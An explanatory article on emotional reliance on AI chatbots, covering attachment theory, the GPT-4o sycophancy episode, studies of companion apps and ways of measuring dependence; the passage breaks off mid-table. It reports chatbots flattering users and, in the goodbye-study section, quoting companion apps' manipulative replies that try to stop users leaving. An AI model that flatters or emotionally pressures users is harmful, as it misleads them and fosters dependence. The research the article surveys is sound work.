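# Emotional reliance on AI chatbots: how serious a harm it is and where it ranks among AI risks

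## What emotional reliance on a chatbot means

Emotional reliance on a chatbot means turning to it regularly for comfort, company or reassurance, whether or not any harm follows. It ranges from telling a chatbot about a quarrel at work or a bad night to treating one as a friend or partner. About one US adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to survey figures cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026). US state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, by the count in the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (Virginia Division of Legislative Services, 2026). Researchers disagree about how much harm such reliance does and how much attention it deserves alongside worries that AI could cause mass death or escape human control.

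A chatbot is a computer program that people converse with in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model. Engineers train the model on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next, then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to make its replies useful and agreeable. The program generates each reply from the conversation so far. Many products also store notes from earlier conversations, so a chatbot can bring up a sister's illness the user mentioned last week.

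Companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends, partners or characters. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are assistants for many tasks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes assistants as neutral and companions as empathetic, with no task to finish and a design meant to support a long-term bond. In surveys the paper reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship.

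But people do not always use a chatbot as its label suggests. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions in which people took loneliness, distress and questions of faith to general-purpose models not originally designed for emotional support. People also use companion apps for storytelling. Nguyen and colleagues examined 155 transcripts from Replika and Character.AI users and set aside 41 because they contained only role-played stories.

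### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

People confided in chatbots long before language models existed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which historians often call the first chatbot. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he intended it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, not as a chatbot.

Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a chatbot that followed simple rules. It scanned a typed sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank, split the sentence around it using a template and recombined the pieces with a stock phrase. "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, the program printed a remark with no content or reused something from earlier. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can respond to a story about a boat trip with "Tell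 me about boats" without seeming ignorant, since the client assumes the question has a purpose. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, which let them keep what Weizenbaum called a "sense of being heard and understood".

Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA and knew it was a program. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum told the story in 1967 and again in 1976, when he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". One anecdote is weak evidence for so broad a claim. According to the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), nobody has established who she was. The famous printed conversation between ELIZA and a "young lady", which later writers often attribute to the secretary, survives in several versions that suggest it was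 tidied before publication. The episode involved a few minutes of typing and no habit, and it supports only the narrower claim that a person can want privacy with a program while knowing that it is a program.

People disagreed almost at once about whether this was good or bad. The Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby saw a future for computer therapy, but Weizenbaum came to find the idea obscene. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied that using programs as therapists "would be moral if it would cure people", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. McCarthy judged computer therapy by its outcome for the patient, whereas Weizenbaum held that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they could, so no trial result could have answered his objection.

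Companies later began selling companionship. Replika appeared in 2017 and let users shape a character to serve as friend, mentor or romantic partner. ChatGPT followed in 2022 as a general assistant, which people also used for emotional purposes. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's Creators Are Worried We Could Get Emotionally Attached*, ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, noted in 2024 that early testers of a new model, GPT-4o, spoke to it as if they had formed a bond, with remarks such as "This is our last day together." When OpenAI replaced that model with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users grieved. In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues quote one who wrote, "I lost my only friend overnight." ELIZA's users had supplied nearly all of the relationship themselves, whereas a modern chatbot has a personality and a memory that a company can change or withdraw.

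### Five things that are easy to confuse

Companionship is the mildest of the related ideas. The communication researchers Banks and Li define it as a coordinated connection between a person and a machine that unfolds over time, feels positive and is valued by the person for its own sake ("autotelic"). *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) adopts this definition. A retired man who talks football with a Replika character most evenings because he enjoys it has companionship, without necessarily relying on it for anything. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) also distinguishes companionship from what a person gets out of it, such as the satisfaction of emotional needs.

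Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot to meet emotional needs. A nurse who tells ChatGPT about her day after each hard shift, and sleeps better for it, relies on it emotionally even if she thinks of it as a tool. Nguyen and colleagues describe such reliance as "not inherently problematic". Confiding in a chatbot once also doesn't amount to an emotional bond. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, classifies conversations under rules against inferring attachment just because someone has disclosed trauma, money worries or trouble in a marriage.

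The signs of emotional dependence are craving the chatbot, distress when it is unavailable, or difficulty managing without it. For example, a student might be unable to settle to anything on the evening the service goes down and check every few minutes to see whether it is back. Questionnaires try to measure this with statements such as "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots", an item that *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) discusses. But an office worker with a deadline might agree with that statement for reasons unrelated to emotion. A scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) is more specific because it covers sadness and anxiety from fear of losing the emotional connection.

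Chatbot use is problematic when the person cannot control it, when it crowds out other parts of life, or when it continues despite harm. A teenager who has deleted and reinstalled Character.AI four times and now sleeps through morning classes fits this description. Long hours alone do not make use problematic. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) repeats a caution from research on other technologies that heavy engagement is harmful only when it causes distress or impairment. No diagnostic manual recognises a chatbot disorder, so "problematic use" describes a pattern of behaviour, not a medical diagnosis.

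Attachment is a bond with one particular figure who provides security. A woman shows something like it if she gets a frightening test result, goes first to one Replika character, and would not accept a different character in its place.

These states often occur separately. Nguyen and colleagues had annotators read 114 conversations from 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI and mark 14 behaviours that earlier research had linked to overreliance, their word for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. At least one behaviour appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), and observable harm that the annotators could tie to the chatbot appeared in 10.5%. The most common behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which appeared in 58 of the 72 conversations. Emotional dependence appeared in 16 and a compulsive return to the chatbot in one.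 Transcripts are unlikely to show lost sleep or missed classes, so the low count is weak evidence that compulsive use is rare. The 63.2% figure should also be read with caution, because one of the 14 behaviours is sharing one's private life, which the rules in *Who's in Charge?* would not count as a sign of attachment on its own.

Company usage adds to the confusion. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add "emotional reliance" to its standard safety tests, but it describes the concern as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to dependence and problematic use. The nurse would not fit this description, so a low rate on OpenAI's measure does not show how many people are like her.

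### What attachment theory requires

The psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later researchers extended it to adult relationships. In Bowlby's account, danger, illness, tiredness or the absence of a protective figure makes a person feel less secure, and the person then seeks out that figure until they feel secure again.

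Attachment theory describes four functions. The attached person tries to stay close to the attachment figure (proximity maintenance) and goes to it for comfort when distressed (safe haven). The figure's dependable presence gives the person the confidence to explore (secure base). Losing the figure, or being kept from it, causes sadness, anxiety and longing (separation distress).

De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four features of attachment. For closeness, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app daily, some of whom left it open while they worked. For separation distress, he cites a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology they were asked about; only the loss of a pet ranked higher. The evidence for a safe haven is a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% of whom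 had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. For a secure base, the evidence is mostly that some users feel more connected to others or practise social skills with a chatbot, and De Freitas concedes that this part of the case is the most tentative.

Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, would not accept that evidence as proof. Writing about robots and other artificial agents, they object that researchers use the word "attachment" without the tests that define it. Ainsworth counted a tie as an affectional bond if it lasts, matters emotionally, is specific to one figure, and makes the person want contact and suffer when involuntarily separated. It becomes an attachment only if the figure also provides security, as a safe haven and a secure base. Researchers have to watch what people do under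 stress to show that the figure provides security, and offer an alternative the person could have preferred to show that the tie is specific. Measuring time spent together cannot replace these tests, because even infants do not reliably attach to whoever does most of their routine care.

Khan and Blagrove have the stronger argument on the strict question. Most of the evidence De Freitas cites is self-reported, and none of it comes from observing users under stress who had another source of comfort available. But the mourning is hard to dismiss, because people who grieve for one version of a chatbot when a replacement is readily available are treating it as irreplaceable, which meets Ainsworth's criterion of specificity. "Attachment-like" is a fair description of what researchers have seen so far.

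Even a proven attachment would not be a harm in itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an experiment whose core measure of attachment was users' sadness at the end of conversations, notes that healthy human attachments also deepen with time. Separation distress is part of the definition of attachment and also a sign of emotional dependence, so a single report of sadness cannot show whether a researcher has found attachment or dependence.

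### Catastrophic risk and the problem of comparison

A catastrophic AI risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the most extreme kind, the risk of human extinction or of ruin from which humanity could not recover. If a small group with little training followed an AI model's instructions to make and release a virus that killed tens of millions of people, that would be a catastrophe. It would be existential if nobody survived or if civilisation never recovered.

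The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers both AI's possible help to makers of biological weapons and emotional dependence on AI companions. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, some studies suggest that AI helps substantially more with such weapons than ordinary internet browsing does, though this needs confirmation. The article also reports evidence of "pathological" dependence in a subset of companion users.

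Trials, surveys and case records can do much to show how severe the harm from emotional reliance is, but they cannot settle how it compares with catastrophic risk. Even if researchers proved that one regular user in fifty ends up lonelier for a year, anyone ranking that harm against an engineered pandemic would still need to estimate how likely the pandemic is, with no past cases to count. They would also have to decide how to weigh a moderate harm that is already happening to many people against a small chance of an enormous one. And they would want to know what another year of work on either problem would change, since work on a smaller problem can do more good if that problem is easier to reduce.

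Ranking matters most if the two concerns compete. Crowding out happens when attention or money given to one risk reduces what another receives. Whether it happens here is a factual question that can't be answered from the severity of either harm. Some decisions don't require a comparison. A parent deciding whether a fourteen-year-old should have Character.AI on her phone needs to know how bad and how likely the harm is, not the odds of a pandemic. But a foundation with one grant to give has to compare the risks if it must choose between a team studying companion apps and a team working on safeguards against engineered viruses.

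## How a chatbot comes to be relied on

Model training, product features and users' loneliness all seem to contribute to emotional reliance on chatbots. How easily it can be reduced depends on the main cause. Developers can change the training if that is the main cause, but if loneliness is, making one chatbot colder may just send people to a warmer one.

### Training on what people like

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers further train a model to make its replies useful and agreeable. They first show the model examples of ideal answers. They then have it respond to prompts, score the responses and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

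People usually judge a chatbot's reply on the spot. Suppose a man writes that his sister has ignored his messages for a week. One reply tells him he deserves better, and another asks whether the two of them had argued. He may well give the first a thumbs-up, but that rating doesn't show whether he and his sister are speaking a month later. Training on many such ratings favours replies that please people immediately. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as exploiting quirks in the people who judge the responses instead of improving the responses themselves. Warmth can arise in the same way, and it is harder to object to because a kind reply is often a good one too.

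OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model it has since replaced several times over, shows unusually clearly how people come to rely on a chatbot. Engineers had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), OpenAI then tested a few candidate versions on some of its users. People preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. OpenAI released HH on 25 April. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

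Users complained at once. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It restored a version from March, which was among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y".

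OpenAI says the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. This is good evidence that training on approval can make a model sycophantic, but OpenAI had also changed the model's memory and training data, and outsiders cannot rerun the training to separate the causes. A few days of flattery also do not show that sycophancy makes people dependent.

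OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behavioural faults as grounds for stopping one. Its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025 the company added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared two versions of the default model on the company's new tests of emotional reliance. By September 2026 the rules in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. OpenAI also trains it not to engage in romantic roleplay with users who appear to be under 18. Astra did better than its predecessor on a test of emotional reliance among under-18s, but OpenAI built that test from difficult cases, so the scores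 don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. In August 2025 OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback", but it didn't say how, so the objection still stands.

### Features that keep people talking

Training shapes a chatbot's replies, but companies also decide when it is available, what it remembers and how it sounds. A chatbot can reply at any hour. Its memory of past conversations makes switching harder, since a rival app has no record of them. Replika replies almost instantly, sells voice calls and awards digital prizes for each day of use, according to Every, a technology publication. Users of companion apps can often design the character's appearance. One user told the Associated Press, "I know she's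 a program", but said "the feelings, they get you" (Hadero, 2024).

In 2024, some testers of GPT-4o's more humanlike voice talked to it as if they had formed a bond, and voice seemed likely to deepen such feelings. But a later month-long trial found that voice made no difference to how users fared, so impressions like the testers' are a poor guide to which features matter.

Researchers have studied much more closely how companion apps respond when users try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. The share of conversations with a goodbye ranged from 11.5% on Flourish, a wellness app, to 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and rose above half in the longest conversations.

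The researchers then audited six apps. They had GPT-4o play the part of a user, exchange four messages with the app and send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used what the paper calls emotional manipulation:

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 |
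| Talkie | 114 |
| Replika | 62 |
| Character.AI | 53 |
| Chai | 27 |
| Flourish | 0 |

The replies labelled manipulative varied widely. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), which a friend might say without ill intent. Replies such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" are harder to excuse. About one in eight manipulative replies described physically holding the user back or refused them permission to leave.

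To test whether such lines work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. It answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines, and people could leave or keep chatting. After the polite farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed 98 seconds. All five lines kept people longer than the polite farewell did. But when the researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, three-quarters of those people had repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were simply being polite.

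A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the "one more thing" line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on an established bond. It doesn't depend on an unusual weakness in the user either, since anyone who hears that there is one more thing to say will tend to ask what it is, while "Goodbye and take care" calls for no answer. The experiments show that a chatbot can delay someone's exit by a minute or so in a paid study where the researchers had told people when to say goodbye, but they don't show that such delays add up to dependence.

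*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a broader test, not limited to goodbyes, of whether a model encourages companionship or keeps some distance. It uses a list of user behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, drawn from 53 Reddit posts about emotionally significant experiences with AI. Language models wrote 368 prompts in which an imaginary user behaves in these ways. Another model scored each reply from the tested model for traits that encourage companionship, such as flattery, claims to humanlike feelings and attempts to prolong the chat. It also scored traits that maintain a boundary, such as pointing out that the chatbot is a program or suggesting that the user talk to a friend.

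All four models in the test, which date from mid-2025 or earlier, encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. When a user expressed love and gratitude, Gemma replied that this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when a prompt concerned friendship or romance. But when prompts revealed loneliness, grief or mental illness, Claude was among the least likely to mention its limits or suggest other help. In every model, the rarest of the traits that encouraged companionship was presenting the chatbot as better than human company.

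A high score on this benchmark doesn't prove that a model is harmful, because the benchmark counts some follow-up questions and some validation of feelings as encouraging companionship, and a good listener does both. Each prompt also got only one reply, judged by one model. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the benchmark with three models as judges, and all three gave different answers in only about 1.6% of cases, but that figure leaves out two-against-one splits. Even agreement among the judges would not show that these traits make real users more dependent.

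### What the user brings

Someone with a full social life may enjoy a chatbot's "I'm always here to listen" and forget it, while someone who has spoken to nobody all weekend may come back for more. Psychologists who study anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts and feelings to things that aren't human, regard an unmet need for company as one of its causes. People who lack company are more likely to see a mind in something that responds to them, and a humanlike style strengthens that impression.

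Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested this idea with 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents. Each read two conversations about a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. In one, the chatbot used warm, personal language ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). In the other, it was supportive but stated that AI has no feelings. On a five-point scale, adolescents rated their emotional closeness to the warm chatbot at 3.62 and to the plainer one at 2.83. More adolescents preferred the warm chatbot than the plainer one, while their parents were more inclined to favour the plainer one. The adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer relationships with family and friends than the rest, and more stress and anxiety.

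This fits the idea that people turn to chatbots to make up for something missing elsewhere. But the adolescents were reading somebody else's conversation, and liking a chatbot's style doesn't mean they would rely on it. The study also measured everything at a single point in time, so it can't show whether loneliness or stress led anyone to use a chatbot.

Attachment anxiety, a persistent worry that other people will leave or do not care enough, is another plausible risk factor, because a chatbot that always answers and never rejects anyone would appeal strongly to someone with that worry. Kaffee and colleagues report that anxiously attached people are more likely to see AI as humanlike and to seek validation from it, but the study they cite for this is about companion dogs and social robots, so it is thin evidence about chatbots.

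Many people who come to rely on a chatbot never set out to find a companion. A student might ask ChatGPT to fix a cover letter, mention that she has had six rejections, get a sympathetic reply and say a little more. The next evening, she might start by telling it how she feels. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University news article, reports that many users of general-purpose chatbots move to social and emotional support within a few days, but it gives no figures. Hong Shen, one of the researchers, describes attachment as "something that emerges over time", which makes it hard to find the right moment to step in.

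Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI have written that ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships", though people may use it that way. This is a fair description of its purpose but a less convincing one of its manner, because the team in charge of its tone had spent years turning what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call a "prudent robot" into a "warm, empathetic friend".

### Wanting without liking, and less time with people

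Research on addiction offers one explanation for why someone would keep using a chatbot that no longer makes them feel better. It separates liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food but still showed signs of enjoying sugar when it was put in their mouths. In addiction, the reverse can happen, and the urge to take a drug grows while the pleasure fades. Applied to chatbots, the theory predicts that some people will feel a growing urge to have conversations they enjoy less and less.

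The goodbye experiments offer a faint hint that desire and pleasure can separate. People who saw the "one more thing" line were much more curious than those who got a polite farewell, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more. The other manipulative lines kept people typing partly by making them angry. So people can stay in a conversation for reasons other than pleasure. But a minute of curiosity falls short of a craving, and showing that desire had separated from pleasure would require measuring both in the same people over weeks, as the steering-vector experiment did.

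Social displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people, could reinforce reliance on the chatbot. A lonely man might feel better after talking to a companion chatbot in the evenings, then turn down an invitation because he is tired and the chatbot is easier. After a few months he gets fewer invitations, is lonelier than when he began, and relies on the chatbot more. A chatbot's unfailing support could also draw people away from others. Talayeh Aledavood, who studied Replika users at Aalto University in Finland, argues that such support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", which take effort and can go wrong. She adds that over time "people stop reaching out", according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a Finnish research institute's account of the study.

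The loop forms only if every step happens. The man's chats might replace television instead of time with friends, and then he loses no company. Or they might help him talk to people. Some of the 18 users the Aalto team interviewed had practised difficult conversations with the chatbot before having them with someone else, such as a supervisor at work. Studies that follow users over months can test which of these is more common.

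### Do companies design for dependence?

Critics often say that companies make chatbots addictive on purpose, and the evidence shows that OpenAI set out to bring people back. By April 2025, the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

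OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it denies trying to hold people's attention and points out that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits can reflect usefulness, but a return rate doesn't distinguish a nurse who comes back because talking helped her from a student who comes back because he can't stop. HH did well in testing partly because people returned to it more. A company that picks versions by that measure can end up with a product that encourages dependence even if nobody there wants one.

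Some people at OpenAI saw the risk. In 2020 its researchers looked into Replika, which then ran on OpenAI's technology, and found distressed users who said they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This supports the charge that OpenAI accepted a known risk, which is serious but different from trying to make users dependent.

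In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. The launch set off what Platformer called the largest user backlash in the company's history, and within about a week OpenAI was restoring access to older models. By October it was letting customers choose a friendlier personality. Some of the pressure to make the chatbot warmer clearly came from users, and the company gave in to it.

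The case against companion apps is stronger in one respect, because daily prizes have little purpose except to bring people back. Most of the apps in the goodbye study also earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so longer use can mean more revenue. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single goodbye exchange. Possessive replies made them much more likely to want to quit the app, but "one more thing", the line that had held people longest, did not. A company that tested its goodbyes for both engagement and complaints would therefore tend to keep that line.

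It is unknown whether any company did this. The study does not establish whether the lines came from training, developers' instructions or something else. On Character.AI, users write many of the characters, so a clingy reply there may come from a script that another user wrote. Flourish produced no such replies. This shows that a company can avoid them, but does not show that the other companies chose to include them.

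A Replika spokesperson told WIRED that its companion lets users log off easily and encourages breaks, which is hard to reconcile with the 62 manipulative replies in 200. According to WIRED's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*, Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study, and Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not respond. The instructions these companies give their models and the results of their product tests would be the best evidence of whether anyone chose those replies on purpose.

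## How reliance is measured

Researchers measure reliance on a chatbot mainly in two ways. They ask people about it in questionnaires, which works only if people know how they feel and are willing to say so. They also look for signs of it in people's conversations with the chatbot, but a few typed sentences may not show what is going on in someone's life.

### Questionnaires

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, tracked four outcomes with questionnaires:

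| Outcome | Possible scores | Average at first measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 |
| Contact with family and friends | 0–5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.20 |

The trial measured loneliness with an eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists have used since the 1970s. People rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" and "People are around me but not with me" apply to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Positive statements, such as "I am an outgoing person", are scored in reverse. When Ron Hays and Robin DiMatteo introduced the short version in 1987, its scores correlated at 0.91 with those from the full twenty items.

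The social contact questions come from a scale that James Lubben published in 1988 for older people. One item is how many relatives a person sees or hears from at least once a month, and an answer of three or four scores 3. Researchers who use both scales can distinguish loneliness from a lack of social contact, since someone who sees family every Sunday can still be lonely.

Dependence on a chatbot has no such history of measurement. Fang and colleagues adapted a 2022 scale by Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues for dependence on other people, and their version covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. For problematic use, they drew on a 2024 scale by Yu and colleagues, which covers compulsive use that damages a person's health or social life. Evidence that questions work for a romantic partner doesn't show that they work for a chatbot, because people may need a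 chatbot for practical tasks, such as finishing a spreadsheet, that they rarely need a partner for.

This confusion of emotional with practical dependence is common. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in August 2026, researchers either write their own dependence scales or adapt scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction. Questions about craving and withdrawal can pick up practical reliance, like that of the office worker with a deadline. Questions about closeness can detect a strong bond without showing that the person has any trouble doing without it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another 2026 review, covered eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI. Five used addiction frameworks, and only three measured dependence as an emotional relationship.

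One result from the trial may reflect this problem. The link between time spent with ChatGPT and emotional dependence was stronger among people who had to discuss impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology, than among people who could talk about anything. The scores alone can't show whether heavy practical use leads to emotional dependence or the questions partly measure practical reliance.

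Emotional dependence averaged 1.45 after a week of use, near the bottom of the scale, so the trial had few severely dependent people to study. An average can also hide large increases in a small group. If five people in a hundred rose from 2 to 4 and nobody else changed, the average would go up by 0.1. It would go up by the same amount if all hundred rose by 0.1, which would be much less worrying.

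Psychologists at Beijing Normal University instead started with interviews when they developed the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI), the 2026 scale that covers fear of losing the emotional connection. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* describes interviews with 52 people who had emotional relationships with chatbots, 35 of whom regarded the chatbot as a romantic partner. The team asked them, among other things, how they would feel if their entire chat history disappeared and the AI no longer remembered them. The team then sorted 477 passages from the interviews into 48 themes, wrote questionnaire items from them and tested the items on 673 Chinese users.

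The final version of the scale has 20 items in four groups: emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. Emotional realism is the sense that the relationship is real, which people can have while knowing they are talking to a program. To validate the scale, the team checked that answers to related items went together, that scores were related to other measures as theory predicts, and that scores differed between groups of users expected to differ. None of these checks requires a clinical examination. The team also takes no position on whether a strong bond is healthy, so a high score is not a measure of harm. The people interviewed were mostly women and 23 years old on average, so items based on their experiences may suit other users, such as retired widowers, less well.

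Another scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026) developed with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States in *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, shows why the difference between a bond and a harm matters. High scorers tended to be lonelier and more socially anxious, but high scores were also associated with positive well-being. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, explains that the scale's 15 items cover emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and respect or moral concern for the AI. Only the second comes close to a harm, so a person could get a high total by feeling close to a chatbot and being polite to it.

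People may also misjudge their own behaviour. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of users showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversation logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The paper concludes that people underestimate how emotionally involved they are. The gap may also arise because a definition of companionship that covers nine in ten users is too broad. Users know why they opened the app better than someone could tell from their logs.

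### Labelling conversations automatically

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also studied conversation logs. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers. Each is a question about a conversation, which a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". One question is whether the chatbot has used a pet name such as "honey". The model receives a short extract and instructions to judge only the last message. In the sample extract, a user calls ChatGPT their best friend and it replies "Neat!" The correct label is "no" because the reply contains no pet name, even though the user was affectionate.

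The classifiers run in two stages. Five broad ones first check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. If one of these finds something, the more specific classifiers linked to it also run. Twelve of the specific ones cover what the user writes, six cover what the chatbot writes and two cover exchanges between them. Using two stages saves a lot of computing, since many conversations have little emotional content, but the second stage doesn't check anything the first stage misses.

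Long conversations also had more chances to receive a false label in the trial, because Phang and colleagues counted a specific label as present in a conversation if it applied to any message. If a classifier wrongly labeled one harmless message in a hundred, and its errors were independent, a conversation of ten messages would have about a 10% chance of a false label, and one of a hundred messages would have about a 63% chance. People who type more could look more emotional for that reason alone. The researchers ran an adjusted analysis to allow for this, and for everyday ChatGPT use they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

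Classifiers let researchers study private conversations without reading them. Phang and colleagues applied theirs to more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and kept only the labels for the study. They linked the labels to internal user identifiers, so they could follow how a person's conversations changed over months and compare the labels with that person's survey answers. But because the study didn't keep the text, no one can go back to a flagged conversation to check whether the user was joking or writing a novel.

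Evidence that the labels are accurate is limited. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier on a small set of OpenAI's own examples and analysed only English conversations. The labels did correlate with users' survey answers, which is somewhat reassuring, although the respondents were volunteers. The researchers present the results as broad patterns and expect some errors in individual cases.

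Even a correctly labeled message is not enough to diagnose the person who wrote it. "I couldn't get through the day without you" might come from a woman who panics when the service goes down, a man thanking ChatGPT for fixing his spreadsheet or a teenager playing a character in a story. To tell them apart, a clinician would ask how long the problem had lasted, how it had affected the rest of the person's life and what else might explain it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that knowing how often they used the chatbot would not be enough.

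### When real cases are rare

If few users are dependent, even an accurate classifier will be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 0.15% of users are truly dependent, which is also the share of weekly users OpenAI has estimated show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose too that a classifier catches 90% of dependent users and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, the results would be:

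| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 135 | 15 | 150 |
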